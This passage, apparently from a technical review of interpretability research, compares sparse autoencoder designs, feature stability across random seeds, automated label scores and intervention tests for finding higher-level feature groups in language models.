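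The nested loss can also distort features. If half the female words in the data were "Lily", the best single direction for the first block would point about 32 degrees away from p, towards c. The later reconstructions counteract this. On an artificial dataset with 20 features arranged in a tree, the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues recovered the true directions with little overlap, while an ordinary SAE showed absorption.

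Their main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 65,536 latents. The nested blocks consisted of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and then all of them. To measure absorption, Bussmann and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's activations to recognise a token's first letter. They then looked for tokens on which the latent for that letter failed to fire fully and another latent made up for it. The comparison was with BatchTopK, a standard SAE that fixes the average number of active latents. With 40 active latents per token, the results were:

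| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The improvement on absorption is large and the loss of accuracy is small, though training took about 50% longer. The language model's loss with the reconstructions inserted was similar for both kinds of SAE, especially at higher L0, and automatic labels described their latents about equally well. The evidence on absorption comes mainly from first-letter features, where researchers know in advance which general features to expect. The improvement may not extend to concepts with less clear boundaries, such as "female word".

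### Hierarchical SAEs: sub-latents under a parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) build the hierarchy into the sparse autoencoder (SAE) in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Each top-level latent, or parent, has a small SAE attached, which works in a low-dimensional subspace and contains 16 or 64 sub-latents. Sub-latents can fire only when their parent does, and at most one per parent contributes to the reconstruction. One parent responds to marriage, including the Hindi word "Shaadi", and has separate sub-latents for divorce and engagement.

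A sub-latent can't absorb its own parent, but one top-level latent can still absorb part of another. If "Lily" gets a top-level latent, the "female word" latent can still switch off on that word. The loss includes an extra term, with a weight of 0.1, for the error when only the parents reconstruct the activations. This term favors meaningful parents, but it doesn't prevent absorption between them, because the dictionary with absorption in the example above has no reconstruction error.

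Muchane and colleagues trained hierarchical SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in several languages. The hierarchical SAE explained more variance than a standard TopK SAE and degraded the model's predictions less at every size they tried, with both 16 and 64 sub-latents. They also report that interpretability stayed the same or improved. The hierarchy adds little computation because only the sub-latents of active parents need to run.

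The gain is less clear if we count variables. With k active parents, up to k sub-latents are active too, so the description of a token can contain 2k values. Specifying one of 16 sub-latents takes only 4 bits, but it is still one more value for the reader to take in. Allowing only one active sub-latent per parent also assumes that the alternatives exclude each other. This suits dog breeds, since a corgi isn't also a greyhound, but it doesn't suit the furriness and size of Bushnaq's imaginary animals, which can occur in any combination.

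### SAE++: a dictionary of directions

*SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a cascaded design, which trains a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. These directions are vectors in the same space as the model's activations, so the second SAE can take them as inputs. If the directions for "truck" and "jeep" activate the same second-level latent, that latent becomes their parent, "vehicle". The two SAEs train together, so the grouping also affects which first-level latents form.

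Zhao and colleagues tested this on the visual processing of three models that take both images and text. For each first-level latent, they averaged the embeddings of the images that activate it, giving more weight to stronger activations. A parent's coherence is the average cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of its children. The mean coherence was highest for SAE++ in all twelve combinations of model and image collection. Its lead over Matryoshka SAEs ranged from 0.005 to 0.519. For Qwen3-VL on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects, the figures were:

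| Method | Mean coherence | Median coherence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE++ | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Clustering the finished directions | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Stacked SAEs | 0.33 | 0.34 |

(Stacked SAEs feed the latent values of one SAE into a second, sparser one, which loses information about which latents were active.) Conventional clustering of the directions after training accounts for about 60% of the lead over Matryoshka SAEs, so much of the advantage may come from grouping by direction rather than from the cascade.

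The median similarity of 1.00 suggests that many parents contain near-duplicates, because truck latents and jeep latents should respond to different images, and their average images shouldn't be identical. Grouping duplicates is useful, but it doesn't produce a more general concept. Joint training could cause the duplication by pulling first-level directions together. That would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that the median fell to 0.83 when they blocked some of the influence between the two levels, and to 0.70 when they blocked all of it.

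When Zhao and colleagues amplified all the latents under a parent, the concept appeared in the model's description of an image in 71% of cases, compared with 60% for the best single latent and 41% for a Matryoshka group. This suggests that the groups are useful for steering the model, in addition to scoring well on coherence. However, the first level is an ordinary SAE, so its latents can still absorb each other. The second-level latents also have no activation value on an image, because their inputs are directions, so measuring a parent's density or its information about the output requires a rule for turning its children's activity into one number.

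### No fixed levels

The meta-SAEs mentioned at the start are also trained on the directions of a first SAE. The calculation is almost the same as in the second level of SAE++, but researchers interpret it in the opposite way. In SAE++, "truck" is a member of the group "vehicle", while in a meta-SAE "vehicle" would be one of the parts of "truck". We therefore can't tell from the calculation alone whether "vehicle" is above or below "truck".

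Such results led Leask and colleagues to argue that SAE latents are not canonical units, meaning that no dictionary gives the one correct set. According to Bussmann and colleagues, Leask's group found that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely. If this continues at every size, each dictionary divides up the same activations differently, and the features a researcher finds depend partly on which dictionary they pick.

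Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a correct set may exist after all. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K features from a list of M, with directions distinct enough for the features to be recovered. They prove that if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary can reproduce the activations with fewer than K active features, and any dictionary with fewer than M features needs at least 2K active features on some inputs. The "Lily" example doesn't contradict this, because c occurs only with p and always at the same strength.

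They also show that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary that is too small should still contain the most common true features. Someone with a tiny vocabulary might invent one word for "tree beside a sidewalk", but would then struggle to describe a tree in a field. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful, and remain so as the vocabulary grows. This leads to three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models (models that turn a text into a single vector):

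- **Size.** Many features of a small SAE should appear in every larger one. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes.
- **Data.** SAEs trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% were shared across pairs of datasets, compared with mostly 0% and at most 15% for principal components, the directions of greatest variance.
- **Hierarchy.** A general feature that disappears through splitting should return in an even larger dictionary, next to its specific versions. For word prefixes, places and species, the largest two sizes recovered every level best, and some general features did disappear and return.

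This is good evidence against the view that larger dictionaries only divide features more finely. But SAEs could also share a bias, so the shared features aren't necessarily the true ones. The proofs also assume a suitable number of active latents, which nobody knows in advance for a real model, and embedding models may differ from models that generate text. Even in the best of these comparisons, 30% of features had no match, so the choice of dictionary still affects which features a researcher sees.

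"Higher" is therefore best understood as a relation between two variables. One could call a variable higher than another if it is active on nearly all the inputs where the other is active, and on many more. A researcher can check whether this holds. It fails under absorption, because a "female word" latent that isn't active on "Lily" is no longer higher than the "Lily" latent. A variable's place in a Matryoshka SAE isn't enough to show that it is higher, because the early blocks contain whatever helps most with reconstruction. This favours common features, and a feature for the full stop may be common without being general.

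### Changing only the random seed

If an explanation relies on features that vanish when someone retrains the SAE, part of it reflects the random starting values. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often this happens by training 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the initial values. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. They counted a latent as returning in another SAE if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any latent there.

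The average latent returned in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were near this average. About 52% were stable, returning in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%. The kind of SAE also made a difference:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 1% |
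| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct the activations with several numbers of active latents. Its higher stability suggests that training for several levels of detail at once can make features more reproducible, though it explained about 1.6 percentage points less variance. JumpReLU, in which each latent learns its own threshold for firing, was as accurate as a TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable latents, but somewhat more of its latents were active.

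Removing the unstable latents did less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to word fragments, capitals or punctuation. Even with longer training, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. These SAEs had hardly any stable latents, although their automatic labels could still score well. Checking whether features recur can therefore expose those that only look meaningful.

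Other papers report lower rates. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often fewer than half of features recur when the seed changes, and Paulo and Belrose found that about 30% did in large SAEs. These figures come from different models and dictionary sizes. Paulo and Belrose also compared the encoders when matching features, and a recurrence rate is hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule.

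### Good scores without the same features

An SAE can perform well without containing features that another SAE would find. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. The smaller amounts were often enough for good functional scores. Even with 5 million tokens, SAEs came close to the 500-million-token SAEs in reconstruction and in detecting a given concept with a single latent. More data didn't systematically reduce absorption, which makes sense if the training objective favours absorption.

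To compare the features, they matched each latent one-to-one with a latent in the reference SAE, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. The two matchings agree if they pick the same partner. A latent counts as shared only if they agree and both cosine similarities also exceed 0.7. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
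| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Agreement on a latent's partner is weak evidence by itself that the two respond to the same thing. In one matched pair with moderate similarity, the latent from the small training run responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. So someone could use the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens to reconstruct activations, but its individual latents are not a sound basis for claims about the model.

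The experiment varies the amount of training data, so it provides little evidence about the effect of random seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both latents have the same index in their dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random values, so agreement across seeds might be even lower. Comparing two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens each, with different seeds, would show how much overlap to expect at best.

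### Partial matches

A yes-or-no matching rule works badly when features split. Suppose a latent in one SAE corresponds to two latents in another that never fire together and account for 60% and 40% of its activity. The second SAE fully represents the original latent, but not with any single latent. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) measures such cases with optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move one distribution of mass onto another.

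Each latent receives a mass equal to its share of the SAE's total squared activation. Moving mass from latent j in one SAE to latent k in the other costs

c(j, k) = 2 × (1 − E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] × E[hₖ²]))

where hⱼ and hₖ are their activations on the same tokens and E is the average over tokens. The cost is 0 if the two always fire in proportion and 2 if they never fire together. A small extra term keeps the solution smooth. All latents compete for the same mass, so one latent can't serve as the full match for several others of its size.

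In the splitting example, 60% of the old latent's mass goes to one new latent and 40% to the other. Their similarities to the old latent are √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and √0.4 ≈ 0.63, so a threshold of 0.7 would accept only the first. Absorption also moves mass between latents. If "Lily" accounts for a quarter of the "female word" latent's squared activation, a quarter of that latent's mass moves to the latent that absorbs "Lily".

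In a comparison of two SAEs on a tiny story model, each SAE had a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my". The transport plan sent 98.75% of one latent's mass to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the receiving latent's mass. Whether they count as the same feature therefore depends on the direction of the comparison. It also depends on the texts used, because the masses and transport costs come from activations. A high fraction doesn't show that two latents have the same effect on the output.

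Suvorikova and colleagues then compared SAEs trained with different seeds on three larger models. Latents with about 10% of the squared activation accounted for 28% to 40% of the total transport cost, while the strongest latents, with half the activation, accounted for only 16% to 29%. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that rarely active latents are the least reproducible.

### Do groups recur better than single latents?

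No study has settled whether broad clusters of related features are more consistent than single features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that they may be, which would be a strong argument for higher-level representations, but the available evidence is only indirect.

In the closest result, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of SAEs trained with different seeds lie in similar subspaces, even though the individual latents differ. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 reliably, but the latents for the plane recurred only about 25% of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane. In GPT-2, however, the subspace of the unstable latents has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, out of 768. A random direction would have about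 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size. The subspaces from different seeds overlapped more than this, but the result concerns all the unstable latents together, not a group with a shared meaning.

Features of small dictionaries also recur well. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with only 15 latents on sentences from a reasoning model, using five seeds, and matched 93.3% of latents between runs on average. This suggests that a representation with few variables can be reproducible, but the 15 latents were trained directly, not formed by grouping finer ones. *PhysSAE* (2026) found that in networks that solve physical equations, matched SAE latents had an average similarity of only about 0.35 across SAE seeds, while a summary measure of where the causal effects were concentrated stayed stable across seeds of the network itself.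 Because different seeds were varied, these two results can't be used to compare latents and groups under the same change.

A direct test would be to train several SAEs with different seeds, group the latents of each with the same procedure, and then match the groups across SAEs. The transport measure allows this because it can give the share of one group's mass that goes to another. However, Suvorikova and colleagues grouped latents by activation strength, not meaning. The test would also need random groups matched for size and total activation as controls, because large groups can match well just by containing many latents. A "Texas" group should recur more reliably than these controls.

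## Label and clustering scores: whether a group is coherent

A group of features is coherent if its members belong together. A group might recur after every retraining and still contain features with little in common. Researchers test coherence by checking whether a language model can recognise the members from a description of the group, or by calculating how similar the members are to each other.

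### Scoring a description

Automated interpretability scoring began with single neurons and latents. One language model, the explainer, reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "cities in Texas". A second model gets the description but not the activations, and has to work out where the feature is active. The better it does, the more accurate the description. There are three common versions of this task:

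- **Simulation.** The model predicts the feature's value on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and the real values.
- **Detection.** The model picks out the texts that contain a token on which the feature is active.
- **Fuzzing.** The model reads texts in which some tokens are marked, and judges whether these are the tokens on which the feature is active.

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation in 2023. It takes a lot of compute, so many researchers now use the other two.

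Patel and colleagues adapted this approach to supernodes. One model describes each feature in the group, and a second condenses these descriptions into one for the whole group. A judge, which is also a language model, then takes two tests:

- **Feature detection.** The judge reads the group's description and ten feature descriptions, and has to find the one that belongs to the group. Guessing gives 10%.
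- **Text detection.** The judge reads the group's description and ten text excerpts, and has to find the five on which features of the group are active. Guessing gives 50%.

The wrong options come from features in the same attribution graph that are in no group.

For a group described as "Texas and its cities", the judge in feature detection might have to decide whether "Dallas and local institutions" fits better than "capital, in the financial sense". The judge can do this by comparing the phrases, without any information about activations. Text detection relies more directly on the network's behavior, because the excerpts are real texts on which features fired. Neither score depends on how the features affect the model's output.

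### Grouping features by function

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group features by their causes and effects instead of their descriptions. They mainly use single MLP neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron and each prompt they compute an attribution profile, which has two parts:

input attribution of token i = x(i) · ∂m/∂x(i)

output contribution to answer j = m × ∂y(j)/∂m

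Here m is the neuron's activation, x(i) is the vector that represents token i, and y(j) is the logit of answer j, which the model converts into a probability. The derivatives measure how quickly one quantity changes with another. Input attribution shows which words of the prompt make the neuron fire, and output contribution shows which answers the neuron promotes or suppresses.

Conventional labels rely on the tokens where a feature fires and the tokens it promotes at that position. Arora and colleagues argue that such labels miss influences over longer distances. When they sampled 128 neurons from each layer, the eight preceding tokens explained the neurons' activity well only in the first three layers.

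They turn the profiles into groups in four steps:

1. For each prompt, compute the cosine similarity between every two neurons' input attributions (a) and between their output contributions (c).
2. Replace negative similarities with zero and combine the two into a harmonic mean, s = 2ac / (a + c).
3. Average s over all prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph.
4. Treat these averages as the strengths of links between neurons, and apply spectral clustering, which looks for clusters with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The researcher chooses the number of clusters.

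Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Their input similarity is 0.9 and their output similarity is −0.8. Step 2 replaces the −0.8 with zero, so the harmonic mean is zero. If their effects on the output were instead unrelated, with a similarity of 0.1, the ordinary mean would be 0.5 but the harmonic mean would be only 0.18. Two neurons therefore have a strong link only if both their inputs and their effects on the output are similar.

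Earlier researchers had grouped features by hand, so there was no agreed standard for a good automatic grouping. Arora and colleagues chose three criteria:

- **Similar function.** For each neuron, let d(own) be its average distance from the other members of its cluster, and d(next) its average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette score is the average of [d(next) − d(own)] / max[d(own), d(next)] over all neurons. It is close to 1 for well-separated clusters and negative if neurons tend to be closer to another cluster than to their own.
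- **Balanced sizes.** The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. It is zero if all clusters are the same size.
- **No opposing effects.** This is measured by the share of pairs within clusters in which the two neurons push every candidate answer in opposite directions. A low share is better, because opposing effects partly cancel when someone amplifies the whole cluster.

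They compared several methods on questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. With 64 clusters, the results included:

| Method | Silhouette | Size variation | Opposing pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmonic mean, normalised (chosen) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalised | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised | 0.20 | 3.05 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, unnormalised | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
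| K-means on the profiles | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |

(The normalised versions adjust for how strongly each neuron is linked to all the others, which discourages very small clusters. Both ordinary-mean versions set negative averages to zero.)

The criteria conflict. The method with the best silhouette, 0.27, has much less balanced clusters than the chosen one, and 5.2% of its pairs have opposing effects. If one cluster were larger and the other 63 were equal in size, a size variation of 2.04 would mean that the largest held 27% of the neurons, while the chosen method's 0.39 would mean that it held about 6%. With 16 clusters, the ordinary mean with normalisation gave the most even sizes, but its silhouette was −0.10.

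Arora and colleagues chose the harmonic mean with normalisation because it mixed opposing effects least while keeping the clusters balanced and cohesive. This is reasonable for amplifying or suppressing clusters, but nothing about neural networks implies that groups should be equally large. A model may well use three neurons to recognise Dallas and a hundred to produce the names of capitals. The 0.0% rate of mixing also follows partly from the method, which gives opposing pairs a similarity of zero. The silhouette of 0.19 is low, since it means that a typical neuron's distance from its own cluster is about four fifths of its distance from the nearest other one.

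The method also labels the clusters, using an explainer and a simulator that work on the profiles. Arora and colleagues tested this labeling on eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit by comparing the automatic descriptions with an expert's. For input attributions, the average correlation between simulated and real values was 0.78 with the expert's descriptions and 0.77 with the automatic ones. For output contributions, it was 0.65 with the expert's and 0.81 with the automatic ones. However, each automatic description was the best of twenty according to the same score, which gives it an advantage over a person who writes only one.

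*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) defines similarity by context. It represents each feature by the model's internal states on the tokens where the feature is most active, and compares these collections of states by optimal transport. Two features that fire on "Dallas" can then be close even if one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, whereas Arora and colleagues' method would keep them apart. Whether a group is coherent can therefore depend on which definition of similarity is used.

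### Grouping features by description

Patel and colleagues use the simplest definition, in which features belong together if a language model groups their descriptions together. For each feature, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini takes five texts on which the feature is active and the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses, and writes a short description. The same model then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, adds the remaining features in batches of 50, and finally merges or removes groups. Patel and colleagues instruct it to keep features that represent a concept, such as "Texas", apart from those that promote the word. They don't give it the features' layers, their token positions or the edges between them.

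They tested this on 15 graphs for Gemma-2-2B that people had already annotated. The prompts included analogies about currencies, simple sums and sentences about Michael Jordan's sport in three languages. The averages were:

| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 | 6.6 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 | 7.1 |
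| Automatic, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 49 | 7.1 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 | 8.3 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |

Random groups score better than guessing, probably because the explainer describes each group after reading about its members. The explainer might describe a group of unrelated features as "Texas, commas and French verbs", which helps the judge to recognise each of them. Random groups are therefore a better baseline than guessing, and both the human and the automatic groups score well above them.

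The automatic groups' lead over the human ones is less convincing. It appears almost entirely in feature detection, which tests whether the descriptions in a group are similar, and the automatic method groups features by that same similarity. Human annotators also consider where a feature fires and what it connects to, so they may have good reasons to combine features with different descriptions. In text detection, the two kinds of groups score about the same. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups did slightly better, at 72.0% against 70.9% for the full automatic version.

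The rise to 93.4% when the method groups all features may also come partly from easier wrong options. These graphs have about 585 features on average. If a grouping covers only 30 of them, many of the remaining features may concern the same topics as the groups, which makes them hard to tell from real members. Fewer such features are left over when the grouping covers 208.

A more demanding test is whether the groups include a step that the model is known to need. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. In 97 cases, one automatic group was labeled with the right state or country. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features that the method missed, and in the third it contained none. GPT-5 mini also saw the question, so it could have worked out "Texas" from "Dallas", though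 it was told to take labels from the feature descriptions. Interventions on these groups, covered in the next section, provide separate evidence that they matter.

Coherence scores also cover only what was grouped. When Patel and colleagues ran the same method on MLP neurons, it grouped only 22% of them, compared with 60% of the transcoder features. For a question about Burlington, the transcoder groups included Vermont, but the neuron groups didn't. A high average score for the neuron groups wouldn't show that such a step is missing.

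### Coherent groups that don't explain addition

Patel and colleagues then tried a task where a good explanation should look quite different from a list of topics. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers along parallel routes, one of which calculates the last digit exactly while another estimates the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 additions with two- and three-digit numbers, and had a language model classify the names of the 1,885 resulting groups:

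| What the group's name describes | Groups | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens in the prompt, such as a plus sign or a certain digit | 1,228 | 65% |
| Producing a number | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 0.6% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

For 114 + 405 and 60 + 90, the groups had names like "plus sign", "digit tokens", "year digits" and "digits and currency". None of these names described carrying, estimating the size of the sum, or looking up the sum of two digits.

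Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% in feature detection and 70% in text detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is internally coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. The group "plus sign" is coherent, since its description is accurate and a judge can easily recognise its members, but the label only repeats what is visible in the prompt. Someone who knew all the groups for 60 + 90 still couldn't explain how the model gets 150.

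Text detection scores were clearly lower than on the 15 earlier graphs, though, falling from 66% to 40% on a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%. This could mean that the score partly reflects the poor quality of the groups, or that the wrong options were harder to rule out because most features in an addition concern digits. Scores for random groups on the same graphs would help distinguish these explanations.

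It is also unclear what went wrong, because the test looked only at names. There are at least three possibilities:

- The groups may combine the right features under vague names. A feature that fires when the sum is near 40 may appear to concern years or prices if the explainer sees it only in five ordinary texts.
- The method may have put features with different roles in the same group because their descriptions sound alike.
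- The expected features may not be in the graphs. Gemma-2-2B may add differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In both of the sums above, the token to be explained was also only the first digit of the answer, for which the exact last digit hardly matters.

Arora and colleagues had more success with arithmetic. They ran their method on all 10,000 additions in a standard dataset, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 256 clusters. When they examined 18 + 24, they found one cluster that was active mainly for sums near 40 or 140, which was automatically labeled "sums near 42", and another that was active for even sums. This suggests that grouping features by their causes and effects across many related prompts can find steps that descriptions miss. But the two studies also used different models, features and numbers of prompts, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Arora and colleagues also examined only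 one sum closely, and suppressing or doubling any single cluster never changed the model's top answer.

The same weakness affects measures that don't use language. For example, an SAE++ group that contains only near-duplicates can have the highest possible coherence.

Coherent groups can still help researchers form hypotheses. Patel and colleagues used their method to annotate 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, and used another model to select ten for human review. They found two of these interesting. In one, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Several groups concerned rivers, although the sentence doesn't mention water, and when the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The groups suggest that the model already represented a river before naming it, which researchers could then test.

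### What a network with random weights can score

If a label score is evidence that a network learned something, it should drop when the network has learned nothing. In an early experiment, Sam Marks, Aaron Mueller and David Bau replaced the weights of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, with random ones and trained SAEs on its MLP layers. Marks reported that the SAEs looked much worse than those trained on the original network. Most latents fired on more than a tenth of all tokens and showed no pattern. The most interesting ones responded to a single word, such as "man". When the researchers kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the network's input) and randomised everything else, some latents responded to a few related words, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

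Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale and with automatic scores. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
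- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- as a control, the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that even the same word looked different each time

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen latents and then judged the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar for the trained and randomised versions too. A researcher couldn't have told from the average scores alone whether an SAE came from the trained model or a randomised one.

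The two results conflict less than they seem to. Researchers at Anthropic earlier found that automatic scores distinguished well between trained and random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also found clearly lower scores for random weights in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

The type of SAE may also have mattered. Heap and colleagues used SAEs with exactly 32 active latents per token. The latents' densities therefore add up to 32, so fewer than 320 latents can be active on more than a tenth of tokens, which is at most 1% of the dictionary for Pythia-70m. The dense, patternless latents that Marks and colleagues saw could hardly have formed in these SAEs. The choice of activations may have mattered too, because the residual stream carries the token embeddings forward directly, while an MLP layer's output has passed through random weights.

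A person sees that a latent for "man" only records which word is present, but it gets a high automatic score because the description "the word man" makes it very easy to predict where the latent is active.

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If p(t) is the share of its activity that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −[sum over all tokens t of p(t) × log₂ p(t)]

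A latent that fires only on "man" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different words has 3 bits. Combining the entropy with the fuzzing score separates the three kinds of network:

| Network | Fuzzing score in the largest model | Entropy over tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | Similarly high | Mostly low |
| Noise instead of embeddings | Close to guessing | High |

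High entropy alone isn't a sign of an abstract feature, since the noise control's latents have it too. A latent is more likely to reflect something learned if it responds to many different tokens and a description predicts it well.

Random networks can produce such clear latents because the text already has sparse structure. Suppose the embeddings are sums of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

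Wx = (WD)z

The result is a sum of the same few components with new directions, so an SAE can still find those components. In experiments with artificial data, Heap and colleagues also found that random networks could make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

Their claim is only about the metrics, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. The paper's original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, could be read as making that broader claim, but the current title is limited to the metrics. The narrower claim is well supported for the larger Pythia models, though a different family of models or a different judge might give another result. It also agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the latents of a random GPT-2 could have high label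 scores but hardly ever recurred across seeds.

Scoring higher-level features therefore requires two random controls. Random groups, like those of Patel and colleagues, test whether the grouping adds anything, but their members still come from a trained network. A network with random weights tests whether the features themselves depend on training. Most of the groups in the addition experiment would probably fail the second test, because a "plus sign" group can score well even in a network that has never learned to add.

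## Interventions in language models: whether changing a group changes behaviour as claimed

A good label score doesn't show that the model uses a group, so researchers test this by changing the group's activity while the model runs and comparing the result with what they would expect from the label.

### Suppressing, amplifying and swapping

A feature acts on the model by adding a vector to the residual stream: its activation a(f) times its decoder direction d(f). An intervention on a group adds a multiple of these vectors:

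change = sum over features f in the group of M × a(f) × d(f)

Setting M to −1 removes the group's contribution (suppression), and setting it to 1 doubles the contribution (amplification). A swap suppresses one group and amplifies another. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". For the California features, a(f) was their activation on a prompt about California.

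Suppose someone suppresses a hundred "Texas" features and the model stops answering "Austin". The group may represent Texas, or the loss of any hundred features might have disrupted the answer. The layer matters too, because a change in an early layer can affect everything that follows, while a change in a late layer acts almost directly on the output. A fair control is therefore a random set with the same number of features in each layer. Birardi and Paulo built such controls for swaps in Gemma-2-2B, and drew the random features from outside every group with a relevant label. The table shows how often the original answer disappeared:

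| Domain | Labelled groups | Matched random sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% |

In three of the four domains, random sets removed the answer more often than the labelled groups did, so losing an answer is poor evidence for a label. The swaps are a better test because a particular new answer is much less likely to appear by chance.

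### Swapping facts in Gemma-2-2B

In Birardi and Paulo's grouping method, probe prompting, a language model writes four or five extra prompts about the concepts in the original one. Fixed rules then group the features by where they fire on all the prompts. On the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is". On the other prompts it fired on "is", "the" or "as", whichever came just before "capital", so the method named it "Say (capital)".

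They tested the groups on four kinds of factual question:

- **US capitals:** the capital of the state that contains a given city (50 cities, 2,450 swaps)
- **Books:** the author of the book in which a given character appears (10 characters, 90 swaps)
- **Products:** the founder of the company that makes a given product (12 products, 132 swaps)
- **Paintings:** the first name of the painter of a given picture (10 pictures, 90 swaps)

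Each question has an input, an intermediate step and an answer, such as Dallas, Texas and Austin. A swap can change the groups for any one of these, any two or all three, which gives seven variants. The default strengths were M = −2 for suppression and M = 20 for amplification. If a swap failed, Birardi and Paulo searched for a better amplification strength. They counted a hit if the target answer, or a recognisable part of it, appeared in the model's continuation. Including the controls, they ran 44,596 interventions.

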